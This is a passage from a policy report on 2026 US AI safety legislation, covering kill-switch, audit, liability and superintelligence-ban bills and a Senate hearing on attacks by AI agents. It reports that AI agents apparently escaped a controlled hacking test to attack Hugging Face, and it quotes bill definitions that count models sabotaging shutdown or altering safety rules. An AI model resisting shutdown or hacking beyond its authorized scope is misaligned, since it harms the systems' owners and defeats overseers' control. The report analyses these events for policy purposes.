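Hartzog warned in 2023 that companies turn audits into box-checking. The bill gives verifiers some reasons to be careful. They must be independent of the AI industry. The government must revoke a verifier's license if models it approved turn out not to be safe enough, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. But each developer chooses its own verifier, and victims of a disaster could sue the verifier only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

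A developer could also apparently ignore some of the verifier's recommendations. The bill fines very large developers for failing to hire a verifier, give it access or respond to its reports, but does not list a fine for failing to carry out its recommendations. The Commerce Department might require corrective action by regulation. Without such a rule, the Secretary's emergency power would be the main remedy.

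### A shutdown mechanism

Russell wanted developers to build in a way of shutting down a system and all its copies. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require part of this. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose development used more than $100 million in computing. Homeland Security would require these companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down.

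The companies would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days. If the Homeland Security Secretary determined that an incident had occurred, such as a model sabotaging an attempt to turn it off, the Secretary could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Ignoring an order could cost $20 million a day.

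The shutdown capability required by Lieu and Moran's bill does not mention copies running elsewhere, the detail that would best link the bill to Russell. Its wording is much closer to the 2025 Hawley–Blumenthal bill. Both define a "loss-of-control scenario" to include behavior contrary to instructions, unauthorized changes to safety rules and interference with shutdown mechanisms. Lieu and Moran's definition is narrower because it requires the system to be pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend. A chatbot that only wrote more words than instructed would not qualify.

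The printed draft of the bill is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, although news reports linked the two. Lieu wrote in an op-ed that the June order against Anthropic's models proved the need for the bill, because the government had used "a blunt trade instrument never designed for AI emergencies." By August he was also citing the attacks, saying in CNBC's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) that unauthorized hacking by advanced models made passage urgent.

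The text may not cover the Hugging Face attack, because an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing," and OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test of their hacking abilities. Homeland Security could argue that this exclusion no longer applied once the agents had left the controlled environment, but OpenAI could dispute that. By contrast, the Stop Rogue AI Act, a September House bill, responded directly to the summer's incidents. According to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), it would have NIST publish guidance on securing AI agents.

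Supporters say a shutdown requirement would help companies sell AI for more important work, because customers would trust systems that somebody can stop. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network said "Brakes are the reason cars go fast" in a release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps. Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*. But a sudden shutdown could disrupt a hospital or power grid that depends on the model. The bill directs Homeland Security to consider this danger and milder measures, such as slowing a model down. A developer also could not use a switch at its data center to stop copies of an open model on other people's machines.

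### A new agency

The 2026 proposals differ over who should be in charge. Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Casar, a Texas Democrat, want a cabinet-level agency, much as Marcus did in May 2023. The FRONTIER Act would put an Under Secretary for AI Security inside the Commerce Department, as the Romney bill would have done, but without requiring Senate approval of the appointment as that bill did. The Kill Switch Act relies on Homeland Security. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) describes a bipartisan transparency bill that would use the Federal Trade Commission, which is closer to Montgomery's preference for existing regulators.

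In 2023, Alstott suggested to Romney four places where the government could put AI oversight. Members of Congress have now proposed all four, counting the Energy Department's role in the 2025 Hawley–Blumenthal bill. This is weak evidence of his influence, because there are so few suitable places.

### Liability

Hawley announced on 29 September that he would introduce a bill making AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to companies, and to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes.

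Marcus and Altman supported holding companies responsible in 2023, but Hawley was already arguing then that people harmed by AI should be able to sue, so he did not need to get the idea from them. A year before his new plan, he and Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025). The plan's treatment of agents that hack other people's systems is new, and the incidents of 2026 explain it better than the testimony does.

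The Senate draft would approach responsibility differently, by requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. This duty resembles the "reasonable care" that Montgomery favored in 2023, but reasonable care is such a common legal standard that the resemblance is weak evidence of a link.

### A halt to development

Sanders and Casar would go much further than most of the witnesses. Their bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. A person who broke the ban could spend up to 20 years in prison. A company would face the "corporate death penalty," presumably meaning its dissolution. The United States would also seek international agreements to stop other countries from building superintelligence.

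Bengio came closest in July 2023, when he proposed a treaty and possible bans on a smaller group of systems. Altman told senators in May 2023 that he disagreed with an open letter calling for a six-month pause.

The definition of superintelligence in Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* has a more recent source, the 2025 Hawley–Blumenthal bill. It covers a system that has, or could easily be modified to have, abilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance," which is nearly the wording of the 2025 bill. But the Sanders–Casar summary drops that bill's conditions on autonomy and self-modification and requires only human-level ability across "a broad range" of tasks. Read literally, the definition might already cover the best models of 2026. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill used its definition only to guide research, while the Sanders–Casar bill would impose prison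 sentences.

Sanders gave reasons for acting other than the hearings. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from his office, cites the summer's incidents and earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if they could not operate safely. His office accuses the companies of not backing up those promises.

The incidents explain the timing of Sanders' September bill, but he already wanted to slow AI development before they happened. In March he introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), S. 4214, which would halt construction of new data centers until Congress passed AI safeguards. According to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the bill opens by citing warnings from Bengio, Hinton and the heads of AI companies, as well as the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Bengio and several company heads had also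 been Senate witnesses, so their testimony is hard to separate from their public statements.

### The hearing of 30 September 2026

Hawley's hearing on attacks by AI agents was a natural occasion to recall the earlier testimony. He and Blumenthal had led the Judiciary hearings of 2023 and 2024, and both were in the room. The witnesses were:

- Chris Painter, president of METR, which evaluates AI models;
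- Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research;
- Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University;
- Kurt Gaudette of the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos;
- Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who had refused to sign its exit agreement.

Hobbhahn recommended compulsory evaluations, as Alstott had, and also recommended that companies preserve their agents' "chain of thought," the written reasoning a model produces as it works. Investigators could use these records to find out what an agent did and why. None of the main proposals from 2023, when Congress was thinking mostly about chatbots, had included this.

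Ohm said the Federal Trade Commission and state courts could already hold companies accountable under existing law. He also wanted strict liability for developers, which is tougher than Hawley's plan. If an agent shut down a hospital's computers, strict liability would require the hospital to show that the agent caused the damage. Under a recklessness rule, the hospital would also have to show that the developer had ignored a serious risk, and the evidence for that would probably be in the developer's files. Ohm saw a role for criminal law too, but warned that hacking laws, which legislators wrote with human criminals in mind, often require proof of intent.

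Roll Call reported remarks by six senators, none of which mentioned the hearings of 2023 or 2024. Hawley talked about reckless products, and Blumenthal promoted the testing bill. Scott and Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, stressed competition with China. Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, asked about incident reporting, which Blumenthal had raised in 2023. A news story leaves out most of a hearing, so someone may have mentioned the earlier testimony, but that testimony does not appear to have been central to the senators' arguments, even though some of their proposals were three years old.

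Other groups also cited recent events as their reason to act. Twenty organizations wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September that the summer's incidents and whistleblower accounts demanded a strong response. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they asked for binding standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits. In November, 26 House members formed a bipartisan caucus on AI safety, citing the Hugging Face attack and an incident involving Anthropic's agents (Wheatley, 2026).

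### The case against binding rules

President Trump and Speaker Johnson opposed strict rules partly for economic reasons. Johnson said Congress should "not smother American innovation." According to a post that Solender cites, Trump argued that AI and data centers would be the greatest economic engine in history, and that China would do nothing to slow its own AI industry. If Trump is right about China, a rule that delays American models for months could end the country's lead without making dangerous AI less likely.

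Opponents of new laws could also point out that the government already has some power. The June order took two models offline without a new statute, and Ohm described other laws that might apply after an attack. Lieu answers that export rules gave officials no clear threshold for acting and no options short of a drastic shutdown. Ohm's examples also suggest that existing liability law works mainly after someone has been hurt.

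Many companies and free-market groups worry at least as much about following 50 sets of state rules. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argued that a federal framework could help consumers and industry only if it replaced the state laws. The FRONTIER Act would override state rules on audits, transparency and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, and the Senate draft would also override state AI laws. The organizations behind the ARI letter wanted states to stay free to go further, and feared that Congress would trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones.

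The White House preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September, the day before Hawley's hearing, Trump and Johnson met privately with AI executives. The White House announced that the executives had signed an accord making each company responsible for developing its own technology safely, with "layers of controls and audits." Trump called the accord "morally binding."

A voluntary accord can take effect much faster than a law, and the companies can revise it as they learn what works. But in 2023 Amodei had already asked Congress to go beyond an earlier set of White House commitments and make safety tests mandatory. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, similarly warned at Hawley's hearing that promises without outside input could be "empty declarations."
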